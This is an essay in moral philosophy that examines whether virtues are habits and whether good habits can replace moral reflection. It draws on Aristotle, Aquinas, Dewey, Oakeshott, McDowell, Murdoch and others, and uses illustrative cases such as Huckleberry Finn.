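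This is a good counterexample to the claim that training in habits is always unreflective, and it shows how a motive that begins with adults can become the child's own. But the reflection may be slight, since a two-year-old who sees the raised eyebrow looks for a missing word, and she could do that for years without considering what she owes to anyone. The comparison with sport also has a weakness, because a baseball player finds out at once whether the pitch was a strike, while Nina can often check her moral judgements only against the reactions of the people who trained her. Parents who thanked their guests but never their servants could teach a child that distinction by the same methods.

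Vigani acknowledges that the habit is not itself a virtue. She also does not explain how habituation and teaching together lead people to do virtuous acts for their own sake, which Aristotle also left unexplained.

### Habits of reflection

Harðarson finds another answer to Peters in the work of the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. Locke thought people act on whatever makes them most uneasy at the time, even if they know something else would be better. He described a drunkard who sees that he is losing his health and his money, but whose habitual thirst still drives him to the tavern. Locke thought people can avoid living like this because they have the power to suspend a desire while they examine it. If they deliberate, they may become more uneasy about doing wrong than about going without what they want.

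According to Harðarson, Locke believed that children acquire this power by habituation, as they learn to wait and to submit to the reason of adults before they have much of their own. Locke relied on shame and the love of praise to motivate them, but he regarded these as a stock on which to graft "the true Principles of Morality and Religion". If Nina has the habit of pausing with the purse in her hand, she has time to think about its owner. The paradox depends on the idea that habit and reflection compete, but a habit of stopping to think is a clear exception. Since a thief may also pause, such a habit does not guarantee that she will think well.

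Curren is more worried that upbringing limits what people can question. He presents this as a dilemma. If the feelings and perceptions people acquire in childhood limit their ability to criticise the morality they grew up with, they can have no rational assurance that it is sound. If there is no such limit, they may reason their way out of the feelings that make them put morality first, and become free-riders who profit from other people's honesty while cheating when it suits them.

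His solution is to make giving and asking for reasons part of the training. He hopes children who grow up doing this will think of themselves as both moral and devoted to the truth. They won't want to make exceptions for themselves, but they will be able to question what they have learned. They can even do so out of loyalty, if their teacher cares more about truth than about being agreed with. Aristotle wrote that piety requires us to honour truth above our friends, just before he criticised a theory his friends had introduced.

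Curren also draws on the philosopher Julia Annas, who suggests that people who acquire a virtue join an invisible community of others with the same ideals, and so may come to feel distant from their own families. A girl in the town where people keep what they find might notice that everyone who loses a purse is upset, ask why their distress does not count, and get no good answer. Whether she would then start returning purses depends on how much she cares about having a good answer. Curren suggests that a natural desire to know and capacity for empathy may provide a starting point, but he admits there is more to say about how teachers build on such motives without undermining them.

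### Does habituation end in childhood?

Peters describes habit as a courtyard that people leave behind, and many philosophers of education discuss habituation only as a method for bringing up children. Wouter Sanderse challenges this in *Does Aristotle believe that habituation is only for children?* (2020). He cites Book 10, where Aristotle says that adults have to keep practising what they learned when young. Many of Aristotle's examples in Book 2 also concern adults, such as people who become just or unjust through their dealings with others.

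Sanderse concludes that adults who already have good habits can continue to develop them, guided by practical wisdom. Suppose Nina, at forty, becomes a manager and realises that she gives the interesting work to whoever asks loudest. She decides to ask the quiet people first, finds this awkward, and keeps at it until it comes naturally. Nobody imposed this habit on her, and she formed it because she had reflected, so two of the paradox's premises are false, at least in her case.

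Aristotle was less hopeful about adults who grew up badly, and he relied on laws and penalties for them. Curzer thinks learners can come to feel ashamed of what they had only been afraid to do, and some of these adults might too. But Aristotle praised a sense of shame only in the young. He thought older people should not be doing anything to be ashamed of, so his view barely allows for someone who starts to improve at fifty.

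## Is a virtue a habit?

By age twenty, Nina returns lost purses promptly and is glad to do it. She became like this through practice, but her honesty may still be something other than a habit. According to the identity claim, it is a habit, or a set of habits, and nothing more. There are good arguments against this if "habit" has its everyday meaning, but some defenders of the claim reply that that meaning is too narrow.

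### One cue, one response

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished habits from intelligent capacities in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). His examples of habits included a recruit's ability to slope arms, which means bringing a rifle to the shoulder on command, and a child's ability to recite multiplication tables. Bill Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, finds four differences in Ryle's account:

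| | Habit | Intelligent capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Needs no care or self-criticism | Needs both |
| Effect of practice | Each performance copies the last | Each performance can improve the next |
| Learning | Drill | Drill, with criticism and example that develop the learner's judgement |
| Range | One kind of performance | Many kinds |

The difference in range leads to an argument against the identity claim:

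1. A habit is a tendency to respond to one kind of cue in one kind of way.
2. A virtue leads people to respond to many kinds of situation in many different ways.
3. So a virtue is not a habit.

The second premise is easy to support. Nancy Snow (2023), in *Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, writes that virtuous dispositions enable people to see when a situation calls for virtue, to reason well about it, and to have suitable motives and emotions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, honest people also prefer honest friends, raise their children to be honest, and are not amused by certain stories of trickery. Rosa's habit of returning things people drop doesn't show whether such stories would amuse her.

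The first premise is weaker. Pollard cites an example from Nathan Brett, a critic of Ryle, about a dentist who washes his hands before each appointment. The dentist no longer decides to do this, so it is a habit. But he does it with care, he was taught why and how, and he could learn to do it more thoroughly. Brett is right that habits need not be mechanical. Still, however well the dentist washes his hands, his habit covers only that one task, while an honest person has to deal with tax returns, job references and awkward questions from friends.

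Someone who holds the identity claim could answer that a virtue is a large set of habits, including habits of noticing and feeling. They would then have to explain how people manage in new situations. Suppose a cash machine gives Nina twice the amount she asked for, which has never happened to her before. If she is honest, she will see that keeping the extra money would be like keeping someone else's purse. Habits that each depend on a familiar cue would not help her, because none of them concerns cash machines. A general habit of noticing what belongs to other people would help, but she could not have that habit without understanding something about ownership, so it has little in common with the recruit's way of handling a rifle.

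### The same acts with different desires

The contrast between continence and full virtue provides another argument that a virtue is more than a habit. If a virtue were only a habit, two people with the same habits would have the same virtues. But a continent person and a fully virtuous person could do the same things in the same circumstances for forty years, and only the second would have full virtue.

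A continent person can act from habit, because people can want what they automatically refuse. A former smoker may say "No, thanks" before he has thought about it and still crave the cigarette. If Dora has to talk herself out of keeping the cash each time, she is deliberating, and habits work without deliberation. But she could hand back purses as quickly as Rosa does and feel a pang every time.

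The best reply is that Dora's pang is a habit too. She habitually wants other people's money and Leah does not, so the two women share only their outward habits. Anyone who counts desires as habits, as James did, can make this reply. It also fits Aristotle's view that practice shapes what people want as well as what they do. But anyone who makes it must give up the simplest version of the identity claim, that virtues are only tendencies to act.

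Thomas Hurka (2014), in *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions*, doubts that a virtuous act requires a standing disposition. He imagines someone who seldom desires other people's pleasure for its own sake, but does so once and gives another person pleasure for that reason. Hurka thinks this act is generous even though it is out of character. His opponents disagree because it does not come from a generous disposition.

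Hurka's view is plausible for single acts. If a woman's selfish neighbour sits up all night with her sick child out of real concern, she has no reason to call his generosity fake. But she would not call him a generous man after one such night, so generosity as a trait may still be a disposition. Hurka's example suggests only that an act can be generous because of what the person wants, even if it doesn't come from habit.

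### Acting from habit and acting for a reason

Many philosophers think habits have nothing to do with reasons. In their *Introduction* (2021), Bermúdez and Felletti describe a widespread view on which habits are automatic, inflexible and unresponsive to reasons. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that good people often act well out of habit. Pollard (2003), in *Can Virtuous Actions be Both Habitual and Rational?*, discusses a conflict that can be set out in four steps:

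1. Virtuous acts are rational.
2. An act is rational only if the person does it for a reason.
3. People do not act for reasons when they act from habit.
4. So virtuous acts are not habitual.

If a virtue were only a habit, the acts that express it would be habitual, so this argument also counts against the claim that a virtue is a habit. Yet its conclusion is hard to accept, because acting readily seems to be part of being good. Pollard points out that if someone has to decide whether to be kind, we have reason to doubt that she is a kind person. *On automaticity as a constituent of virtue* defends a qualified version of the thesis that acting automatically is part of virtue.

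Pollard starts with the kind of control people have over their habits. He borrows an example from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a driver lets his car coast downhill because he is happy with its speed and direction. The driver does nothing, but he is still in control, since he would steer or brake if he needed to.

Pollard thinks people control their habits in a similar way. They can notice when there is good reason to intervene, and then intervene. On his habitual walk to work, for example, he might go round a crowd, and he would give up the walk if floods had closed his workplace. Other people could call him negligent if he failed to notice such things, but not for a reflex such as a knee jerk.

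This explains well why people are responsible for what they do from habit, but Pollard recognised that it does not make habitual acts rational. Rosa might have a reason if she stopped herself from returning a purse, but that does not show that she has one when she simply hands it back.

He offered two ways to fill the gap. In *Habits in action*, he rejected the second step of the argument and held that an act can be rational even if the person does not do it for a reason. In his 2003 article, he showed how to keep that step by treating reasons as even more independent of people's minds than other philosophers had supposed. Someone acting from habit could then be acting for a reason.

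The permissive view makes it too easy to be rational. On this view, Rosa is rational when she returns a purse, but also when she buttons her coat. Virtue ethicists want to know whether she returned the purse because it was someone else's.

John Cooper's interpretation of Aristotle, which Pollard discusses, is more helpful here. Cooper thinks a virtuous person must have reasons that would amount to an argument if she spelled them out, but she need not go through the argument before acting. If someone asked Leah why she ran after the woman, she could say that the woman had dropped her money. This is her real reason if it explains what she did. In that case, she probably wouldn't have run if she had seen the woman throw away an empty purse.

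Felletti argues in her dissertation that habits are connected with reasons through their history, because habitual acts remain connected to the goals that led the person to develop the habit. This account works well for habits that people form on purpose, as Nina did when she became a manager and decided to ask the quiet people first. It works less well for Rosa, whose habit began in early childhood and may have had more to do with her parents' goals than her own.

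Even if habitual acts can be rational, they may not meet Aristotle's requirement that virtuous people choose what they do. The philosopher Jan Brázdil (2021), in *Role zvyku a automatizace v morálním charakteru*, cites passages in which Aristotle wrote that nobody chooses anything suddenly and that people should deliberate slowly. Brázdil accepts that experienced people can automatically grasp a situation and how to deal with it, but he thinks they must also consciously aim at something fine or just.

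He acknowledges that Aristotle admired people who stand firm in sudden danger, and treats courage as a somewhat special case. But courage is not very special, because a person who has to answer an unexpected question truthfully, or catch a stranger who stumbles, may also have no time to form a conscious aim.

### Automatic goals

Snow (2016), in *From 'Ordinary' Virtue to Aristotelian Virtue*, uses psychological research to explain how habits could be intelligent. Some psychologists hold that a situation can activate a person's goal without their awareness, and that they then pursue it automatically. Snow thinks people can develop virtues this way while trying to do something else.

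Snow gives the example of Sam, who wants to be a good father. He teaches his son to eat and walk and answers his many questions, and over time he becomes patient without having set out to. Now, when his son needs patience, the situation activates Sam's goal and he responds without thinking. In Snow's view, he still acts for a reason, because his goal explains what he does.

A single goal can also guide different acts in different situations. Sam is patient at mealtimes, on the playground and over homework, and he may become patient with other children and adults. Snow's account therefore addresses both the worry about reasons and the worry that each habit has only one cue.

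But many psychologists would deny that Sam is acting from habit. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) maintain that familiar cues trigger habits without activating a goal, which distinguishes habits from the automatic pursuit of goals. Bernacer and Murillo (2014), in *The Aristotelian conception of habit and its contribution to human neuroscience*, describe how experimenters test for habit. They teach an animal to do something for a reward, then make the reward less attractive or stop the action from producing it. If the animal carries on, they classify its behaviour as a habit.

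Suppose a thief drops a stolen purse while running from its owner, and Rosa picks it up. If she has only a habit in the experimenters' sense, she will hold it out to the thief. If she keeps it for the owner, something besides habit is guiding her. By this standard, her behaviour is less of a habit the more it resembles honesty. Bernacer and Murillo think the standard is too narrow for human beings, since even tying one's shoelaces is both habitual and directed at a goal.

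Snow's account does not fully support the identity claim either, because she thinks Sam has only what she calls ordinary virtue. He is patient because it helps him be a good father, and if it stopped helping, he would have reason to give it up. To have full virtue in Aristotle's sense, he would have to choose patience for its own sake.

Snow suggests that he could reach that point by reflecting on his life, perhaps after a friend remarks on how calm he has become. Suppose he then has a bad week in which patience gets him nowhere with his son. If he thinks it was still better to be patient than to get his way by snapping at the boy, he has come to value patience in itself.

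### *Hexis*, *habitus* and "habit"

The claim that a virtue is a habit is popular partly because of translation. Aristotle held that virtues of character come from *ethos*, or habit, but that each of them is a *hexis*, or state of character. Latin translators rendered *hexis* as *habitus*, which later became the English word "habit". *Hexis* and *habitus* come from the Greek and Latin verbs for "to have". Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2014), in *A genealogical map of the concept of habit*, trace *habitus* back to both *ethos* and *hexis*.

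English readers may therefore find "habit" both in Aristotle's account of how people acquire virtues and in his definition of them. "Virtue is a habit" is a fair translation of a Latin sentence about *habitus*, but it misleads anyone who thinks of Rosa's routine. People acquire both a *hexis* and a habit by repetition, and both are hard to lose, so one translator exaggerated in calling a *hexis* almost exactly the opposite of a habit. But a virtuous *hexis* is flexible, unlike a routine.

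In the *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas defined a virtue as a good operative *habitus*. It is operative because it is a source of action, unlike health, which he counted as a *habitus* of the body. The word "good" distinguishes it from a vice, which is a bad operative *habitus*. This definition did not reduce virtue to routine, because Aquinas had a separate word, *consuetudo*, for conditioning that does not involve the will.

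Aquinas thought that some human powers do not need a *habitus*. A healthy eye sees whatever is in front of it. But people can desire and choose in many different ways, so they need something that inclines them to desire and choose well. With the right *habitus*, they act well consistently, promptly and with pleasure.

Aquinas's *habitus* differs from a habit in the everyday sense. He denied that other animals can have one, because it can exist only in powers that are rational or can obey reason. He also said that people use a *habitus* when they choose to. James remarked that people sometimes take out their own latchkey on a friend's doorstep. They don't choose to do this, so it shows the influence of a habit but not the use of a *habitus*. Kant distinguished free from unfree skills for a similar reason.

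### Virtues without practice

Aquinas also believed in virtues that no amount of practice could produce. He inherited a definition of virtue, compiled from Augustine's works, that described it as something "which God alone works" in a person. He applied that clause to what he called infused virtues, which God gives people directly. These include faith, hope and charity, as well as infused versions of moral virtues such as temperance. Acquired temperance makes people eat in a way that keeps them healthy and clear-headed, while infused temperance has a religious aim and may lead them to fast.

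An infused virtue is a *habitus*, but it differs sharply from a habit in the modern sense, because a person can have it without the repetition that forms a habit or the ease that usually comes with one. Aquinas held that baptised infants have infused virtues, although they have never practised anything. He also held that an adult can have an infused virtue and still find it difficult to act on, because of tendencies left over from an earlier way of life. A drunkard who received infused temperance, for example, might still struggle to walk past a tavern.

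If there are infused virtues, some virtues are not habits, and the acquisition claim is true only of the others. Someone who does not share Aquinas's religious beliefs has no particular reason to believe in infused virtues. But Aquinas did not think a *habitus* had to come from practice, which matters to anyone who cites him in support of the view that virtues are habits.

### Virtue as a skill

In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), the philosopher Julia Annas compares virtue with a practical skill to explain how it can be quick and effortless without being routine. Someone who drives the same route to work every day eventually stops thinking about it, and on a Saturday may head for the office when he meant to go to the shops.

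An expert pianist no longer thinks about where to put her fingers. But as Snellen (2017) explains in *Akrasia as an Intelligent Disposition*, Annas thinks the pianist's playing expresses her thoughts about the piece. She can vary how she plays it and teach other people.

Annas thinks that virtues, like skills of this kind, involve a need to learn and a "drive to aspire". Learners with this drive try to understand what they are doing, direct themselves and keep improving. Nina began by copying her mother. To become honest, on this account, she had to understand why her mother returned purses, work out for herself what honesty required in other situations, and want to get better at it. She does not need to think about her reasons when she acts, but she should be able to give them if asked.

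Matt Stichter, another philosopher who compares virtue with skill, rejects this last requirement. According to Brázdil, he relies on research by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who concluded that experts normally do what works without deliberating. Many of them cannot explain their decisions by citing rules or principles. If virtuous people are like these experts, they may not be able to explain their decisions either.

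Stichter may be right about experts, but explanations matter more in morality. A chess player who cannot explain a move can point to the games she has won, whereas a woman who reports a colleague for fraud and cannot say why it was right has no such record. Good people need not all be articulate, but an honest person should at least be able to say that the money belonged to someone else.

Another objection is that skills are morally neutral. A forger can practise carefully, understand what he is doing and always try to improve.

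Snellen reports that Annas accepts that vices can develop in a similar way, for example when someone gets better at making money without letting honesty restrain him. The comparison with skills therefore helps to distinguish virtue from routine, but to distinguish it from vice Annas also needs an account of which goals are good. This is not a serious problem for her if she claims only that virtues resemble skills, but it is for anyone who thinks that being skilful is enough for virtue.

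The comparison also fits some virtuous people better than others. People have to work at becoming concert pianists, but Sam became patient without trying to. *Moral Identity and the Acquisition of Virtue* (Krettenauer and Stichter, 2023) describes people acquiring virtue through deliberate practice. Such practice might help Sam improve from now on, but it doesn't explain how he first became patient.

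### Dewey's wider meaning

The American philosopher John Dewey used "habit" in a much broader sense in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). For Dewey, a habit is an acquired readiness to respond in certain ways, and repeating the same act is not essential. People have habits of desiring, perceiving and thinking as well as of moving their bodies. A person's character consists of these habits and how they affect one another. Dewey admitted that he was stretching the ordinary meaning of the word.

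Dewey's usage had a long tradition behind it. Barandiaran and Di Paolo distinguish two historical trends in thinking about habit. One runs from John Locke and David Hume to behaviourism, and treats habits as automatic links between separate elements, such as a stimulus and a response. The other goes back to Aristotle and includes Dewey's movement, pragmatism. Its members do not oppose habit to reason, and they see a continuous range between reflective and unreflective action.

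If Dewey's definition is right, the arguments against the claim that a virtue is a habit are much weaker. On his definition, a single habit can lead to many kinds of behavior, and Dora and Leah have different habits because they want different things. People can also act from habit and for a reason at once, because habits shape how they think. Dewey gave habits a role even in deliberation.

The claim that a virtue is a habit is now much weaker. Aristotle and most virtue ethicists would agree that a virtue of character is an acquired condition that shapes what people want and choose. The contrast with tea-drinking would apply only to simple habits.

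Aquinas would still object that God gives some virtues to people who did nothing to acquire them. Other philosophers would object that reason can sometimes move people to act in ways that do not depend on their past activity. These are real disagreements, but they have little to do with whether Rosa's routine is enough to make her honest. If someone told her that she needed only good habits, in Dewey's sense, that would include good habits of thought.

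## Can good habits take the place of moral reflection?

If habits include habits of thought, as they did for Dewey, few people would deny that good habits are enough for living morally. The claim is more controversial when "habit" means something that works without deliberation, like Rosa's routine with purses. On that reading, people with the right upbringing don't need to ask what they should do or why. Michael Oakeshott made the best case for a view close to this.

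### Oakeshott's two forms of moral life

In *The Tower of Babel*, Oakeshott contrasted two forms of moral life. In the first, people act from "a habit of affection and behaviour". They do not consult a rule or an ideal, and they act "as nearly as possible without reflection". He pointed out that everyone acts this way in emergencies, when there is no time to think.

In the second form, people reflect and then apply a moral standard. Some only follow rules, but the more ambitious pursue ideals such as social justice. They have to decide in the abstract what their ideals are, put them into words, work out how to apply them, and defend them against critics.

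Oakeshott thought people acquire the first form as they acquire their native language. Children copy the people talking around them before they learn any grammar, and imitation gradually becomes what he called "selective conformity". In the same way, a girl whose family keep their promises learns to keep hers, though she may never state a rule about it. Grammarians later describe how people already speak, and Oakeshott thought moral ideals also come later, when people reflect on how they already behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott*, he called the rules of a practice "abridgments" of its customs, habits and skills.

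He had several reasons for thinking it dangerous to put ideals first. One was that only a person who is "something of a philosopher and something of a self-analyst" can fully take part in such a morality. Another was that people who measure every act against a vision of perfection find it hard to act, and may have no idea what to do even when they know exactly what to think.

Oakeshott also feared that ideals turn into obsessions. Laursen (2013), in *Michael Oakeshott, Wendy Brown, and the Paradoxes of Anti-Moralism*, quotes his remark that "a passion for righteousness has made many a man hard and merciless". Oakeshott thought every admirable ideal has an equally admirable opposite, as liberty has order and justice has charity, so people who chase one tend to forget the other. They are also reluctant to revise a principle once they are sure it is right. He was more tolerant of individuals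 who take this risk than of societies that give up their customs for an ideal, because only the individual has a forgiving society to fall back on after failing.

Oakeshott denied the common view that custom is more rigid than reflection. He wrote that custom is not blind but only "blind as a bat", presumably because bats find their way about well. He thought people adapt customs to circumstances in the same way that speakers change a language, which they do all the time and without anyone directing it, by small variations that others pick up. The changes are never great or sudden, and he believed that revolutions usually happen where people have resisted change for too long.

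The comparison with language works better for how people learn a morality than for how they improve one. It hardly matters which way a language drifts as long as its speakers still understand one another, but customs can drift towards cruelty as easily as towards kindness, and people who just follow them will not notice which way they are drifting. People with a passion for righteousness also contributed a good deal to some of the greatest moral improvements, such as the abolition of slavery. Laursen cites an older complaint by Neal Wood, who asked how tradition can be a standard if it is always changing.

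Oakeshott did not think that habit alone was enough. He treated both pure habit and the pursuit of ideals as extremes, and said the pursuit of ideals was "not, by itself, a possible form of morality at all". As Laursen notes, he thought there would always be some of each. He called a morality without reflection "defective". People with only habits could not explain or defend what they did, and their customs might decay into superstition. He valued ideals as a means of criticising habits, but in *The Tower of Babel* he objected to a reversal of roles, in which people expect conscious reflection to produce their conduct and leave habit only to criticise it.

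Callahan (2025), in *Michael Oakeshott Goes Fishing*, argues that Oakeshott's many paired contrasts are abstractions, and that Oakeshott had nothing against abstractions as long as people did not mistake them for the whole of what they describe. A map of Budapest is useful, but nobody could rebuild the city from it alone. If Callahan is right, the morality of habit is only one side of any actual moral life, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a plan for living.

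Oakeshott rejected the claim that good habits are enough for morality. He thought habit should guide conduct and reflection should correct it. He supported this view with the example of a man who preaches social justice but has no "habit of ordinary decent behaviour". Most people would rather have a neighbour with the habit and no theory. That is a reason to think habits matter more than theories, but it doesn't show that habits are enough.

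### What a kind person knows

In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) gives a different argument for distrusting moral rules. He agrees with Socrates that virtue is a kind of knowledge, but denies that anyone could write it down as a code. He thinks that however subtle the rules are, applying them mechanically will sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote them. For example, "Comfort a friend in trouble" is usually good advice, but not when the friend wants to be left alone. An exception for friends who say they want to be left alone would fail when a friend doesn't mean it.

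McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the objection that a person who judges consistently must be following some rule, even if she can't state it. A pupil told to keep adding two does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, believing he is going on as before. His earlier answers fitted both the teacher's rule and whatever he had in mind. McDowell concludes that even when there is a rule to state, as there is here, people who continue the series correctly depend on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing. If arithmetic depends on such a sense, the fact that moral judgement does too is no objection to it.

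On this view, pupils learn morality from examples and some talk about why each response was right, and then manage new cases by themselves. Oakeshott would have agreed. But McDowell thought that pupils learn to see what a situation calls for and to act for that reason, rather than acquiring a habit that works without thought. He wrote that a kind person's behaviour is not the result of "a blind, non-rational habit or instinct", like that of a lioness defending her cubs. The kind person need not be articulate about her reason, and may think only that her action is "the thing to do".

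McDowell also imagines a pupil who correctly continues to 1,002 and 1,004 but feels detached from what he is doing, as if "a sheer habit has usurped his reason". He writes the right numbers, but they no longer seem right to him. Something similar could be true of Rosa. If she hands back purses without any sense that she ought to, she behaves like McDowell's kind person but lacks the perception that explains that person's behaviour.

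McDowell also did not think that seeing correctly is always quick or easy. When two people disagree about a hard case, one may end up saying, "Don't you see?" But she can also redescribe the case or explain why the disputed concept matters, and McDowell counts these as appeals to reason even though they prove nothing. People may need to reason with themselves in the same way. His argument therefore supports trained perception together with reflection, not trained perception alone.

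McDowell's account also leaves more room for principles than it may seem to. Perhaps the fact that an act hurts someone always counts against it. But a person couldn't work out from that principle alone when to hurt someone's feelings for the sake of something more important, and would still need the judgement McDowell describes.

### New situations and conflicting habits

Suppose Nina takes a DNA test and discovers a half-brother whom her late father never mentioned. He asks to meet the family. Her mother is frail and knows nothing about him. Nina has excellent habits, but she formed none of them in situations like this.

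A defender of habit could point out that fluent speakers produce sentences they have never heard before. Novelty alone is no problem for a well-trained person. If Nina found a lost phone instead of a purse, she would return it without having to think. The letter is harder because it resembles several familiar things. Telling her mother might be like passing on family news or like betraying her father's confidence. Nina has habits for both, but they cannot help until she has decided which comparison matters more. She may see the answer at once. If she doesn't, she needs to think about it or talk to someone, and a person who could do neither would act on whichever resemblance struck her first.

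Good habits can also conflict. McDowell gives the case of an act that will upset one person but that another person has a right to. Rosa, a housing officer, might habitually help people in distress and also make people wait their turn. If a man breaks down at her desk and begs for the next free flat, but a family has been waiting longer, her two habits conflict.

If she has only these two habits, she will presumably act on the stronger one. But its strength depends on how often she has practised it, not on who should get the flat. The defender could give her a third habit, of putting people's rights before other people's feelings. That would help her in the housing office, but at a funeral it might lead her to remind the widow of an unpaid debt. McDowell thinks nobody can rank such concerns in advance for every situation. In his view, a virtuous person instead sees one fact as the important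 one, and what she sees depends on her whole conception of how to live.

In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey argued that deliberation begins when something blocks action, as when habits conflict with one another or with a new impulse. The person then tries out different acts in imagination, which Dewey called a "dramatic rehearsal". Rosa, for example, pictures giving the man the keys, then pictures the family finding out, and recoils. She pictures turning him down but telephoning every hostel in town, and finds she is willing to do it. Rehearsing helps because she can take back an imagined act. Deliberation ends when she imagines something that prompts her to act.

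On this account, reflection depends on habit rather than directing it from outside. Rosa's habits supply her reactions to each scene she imagines, so a person with bad habits will usually deliberate badly. Defenders of habit can welcome that, but it does not show that good habits are enough for morality, because rehearsing the scenes is a kind of reflection that Rosa needs.

Rosa might also make the mistake of settling on an act because it is easy to imagine doing. Dewey tried to address this problem by distinguishing reasonable choices, which take account of all the competing tendencies, from choices in which one strong desire overrides the rest. The distinction helps Rosa, who cares about both the man and the family, but it is less help to people whose upbringing did not give them a concern they ought to have.

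### Huckleberry Finn

The best-known example of such an upbringing comes from a Mark Twain novel. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses the chapter in which Huck, a white boy from Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has run away from slavery. Nobody taught Huck any principles when he was small, and he has since picked up those of his neighbours, who regard owning a slave as much like owning anything else. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck begins to feel guilty because he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never done Huck any harm.

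Huck sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has now, and Huck feels sick. When two men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth, fails, and says the man is white. He believes he has done wrong because he was too weak to do right.

Bennett describes this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, and stresses that all Huck's reasons support the bad morality. Huck has only a feeling against turning Jim in. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a reply in the same journal, points out the awkward consequence that the victory of sympathy is then "a triumph of irrationality over reason".

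Huck's story is a problem for anyone who trusts a community's habits, because his community trained him to feel guilty about helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. It is also a problem for anyone who trusts reflection, because the more Huck reflects, the closer he comes to betraying Jim. A defender of habit could say that weeks of sharing a raft had accustomed Huck to treating Jim as a friend, and that this served him better than his principles did.

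Bennett's discussion of Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, further supports this defence. Himmler told SS generals that they deserved credit for carrying out mass murder and remaining "decent fellows". He thought a strong man feels sympathy but overrides it for the sake of his principles. He is a far more terrible example of what a person can do in the service of an ideal than any Oakeshott gives.

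Still, Bennett does not think that people should always follow their sympathies. A mother who cannot bear to hand her sick, screaming baby to the doctor may harm the child. Huck's sympathy is also limited to people he knows. After lying to the slave-hunters, he concludes that doing right is too much trouble and decides in future to do "whichever come handiest at the time". If the next runaway he met were a stranger, he might feel no friendship for her, and he would still have his old reasons for turning her in.

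To help her reliably, Huck would have to ask whether his experience with Jim had shown that something was wrong with his neighbours' view of slavery. Bennett says it never occurs to Huck to question that view. So Huck needs to reflect more than he does, and in a different way, since he only applies principles he takes for granted. Huck himself thinks that someone who doesn't "get started right when he's little" has no chance. Aristotle might have agreed that an early start is important, but Huck is wrong about which of his responses show that he had a bad one.

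Philosophers disagree about whether Huck deserves credit for protecting Jim. James Montmarquet thinks he does not, because Huck does not believe that he ought to do it. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects that view. McDowell's point that a kind person need not be articulate suggests a way to defend Huck. If Huck protected Jim because Jim needed and trusted him, he responded to a good reason, even though he would not have called it one. Twain later described the episode as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". Even so, good feelings are an unreliable guide for someone who mistakes them for weakness.

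### A second look at a daughter-in-law

So far each case has been about what someone should do. In *The Idea of Perfection* (1964), the British philosopher Iris Murdoch described a case in which no one's behaviour is at issue. A woman, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife, D, good-hearted but common, noisy and childish. M has excellent manners and never lets this show. Murdoch adds that D may have emigrated or died, in which case M can no longer treat her differently.

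M is intelligent and fair-minded, and it occurs to her that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous. "Let me look again," she tells herself. Over time she comes to see D as spontaneous rather than undignified, and youthful rather than childish. Murdoch thought it obvious that M has been active in the meantime and that this activity is morally important. If habits are only habits of outward behaviour, they leave this activity out, because M's manners were perfect from the start.

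A defender of habit can reply that M also had a habit of looking down on people like D, and that she has replaced it with a better one. This describes the change fairly but doesn't explain how it came about. The old habit caused no trouble and nobody else knew about it, so nothing in her circumstances prompted her to drop it. She dropped it because she suspected she was being unjust.

Murdoch allowed that some people would say M had deceived herself, perhaps because she wanted to think that her son chose well. The example assumes that M can see D more or less accurately, and that jealousy was distorting her view. If D really was insufferable, a fair second look should have confirmed it. So M could not simply train herself to think well of D, as she might train herself to smile at her, but had to be willing to find out what D was like.

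### Is reflection itself a habit?

In all four cases, a defender of habit can also reply that stopping to think is itself a habit. Nina may habitually talk things over before she answers a difficult letter, and M may habitually ask whether she is being fair. Locke thought children could learn to suspend their desires while they examined them. If reflection is one of the good habits, perhaps good habits are enough.

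This reply keeps the wording of the sufficiency claim but gives up half of its content, because anyone who lists reflection among the habits people need has conceded that people need to reflect. Oakeshott, McDowell and Murdoch could all accept the revised claim, and so could most people who set out to deny the original.

In his foreword to Delacroix's *Habitual Ethics?* (2022), the British philosopher Simon Blackburn argues that no faculty of reason stands above people's habits and feelings and judges them all at once. What people regard as reasonable depends on "the mutinous crew of sentiments and habits" they already have. They can still criticise themselves, because they can rely on some habits while they test others, just as they check one belief about the world by taking others for granted. Anyone who believes that reason can judge from outside habits and feelings will disagree with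 Blackburn about what reflection is. But he still thinks people need to reflect, be self-critical and listen to others.

Having a habit of reflecting is also different from reaching a good conclusion. A habit may get M to look again, but what she then sees should depend on D. If habit also settled the result, so that M always ended up thinking better of people, she would not really be reflecting. Huck has the opposite problem, because he readily examines his conscience but never questions the principles he finds there.

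If Blackburn is right, how far people can correct their habits depends partly on how many of those habits are already sound. Someone whose upbringing was bad in every respect would have no sound habit to test the others against. But Huck had his friendship with Jim, which could have given him a reason to doubt what his neighbours had taught him about slavery.

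## What role do habits play in consequentialist ethics?

Blackburn argued that people can test some of their habits only by relying on other habits. They still need some idea of what makes one habit better than another, and for consequentialists the better habit is the one with better results. Yet some consequentialists also advise people to act from habit and seldom think about results. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill saw no conflict between this advice and consequentialism, although it can look like giving up the theory.

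### Mill on the habit of willing

Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), argued that people desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and the things that have become part of it. He expected critics to object that virtuous people pursue their purposes without thinking of pleasure, and persist even when this brings them more pain than pleasure. Mill agreed, and attributed this to habit. In his view, will grows out of desire but can separate from it. A person at first keeps her word because she wants to, but once this is a habit, she may want to keep it only because she has resolved to. *Happiness desire and will*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes another passage in which Mill wrote that a "habit of willing is commonly called a purpose".

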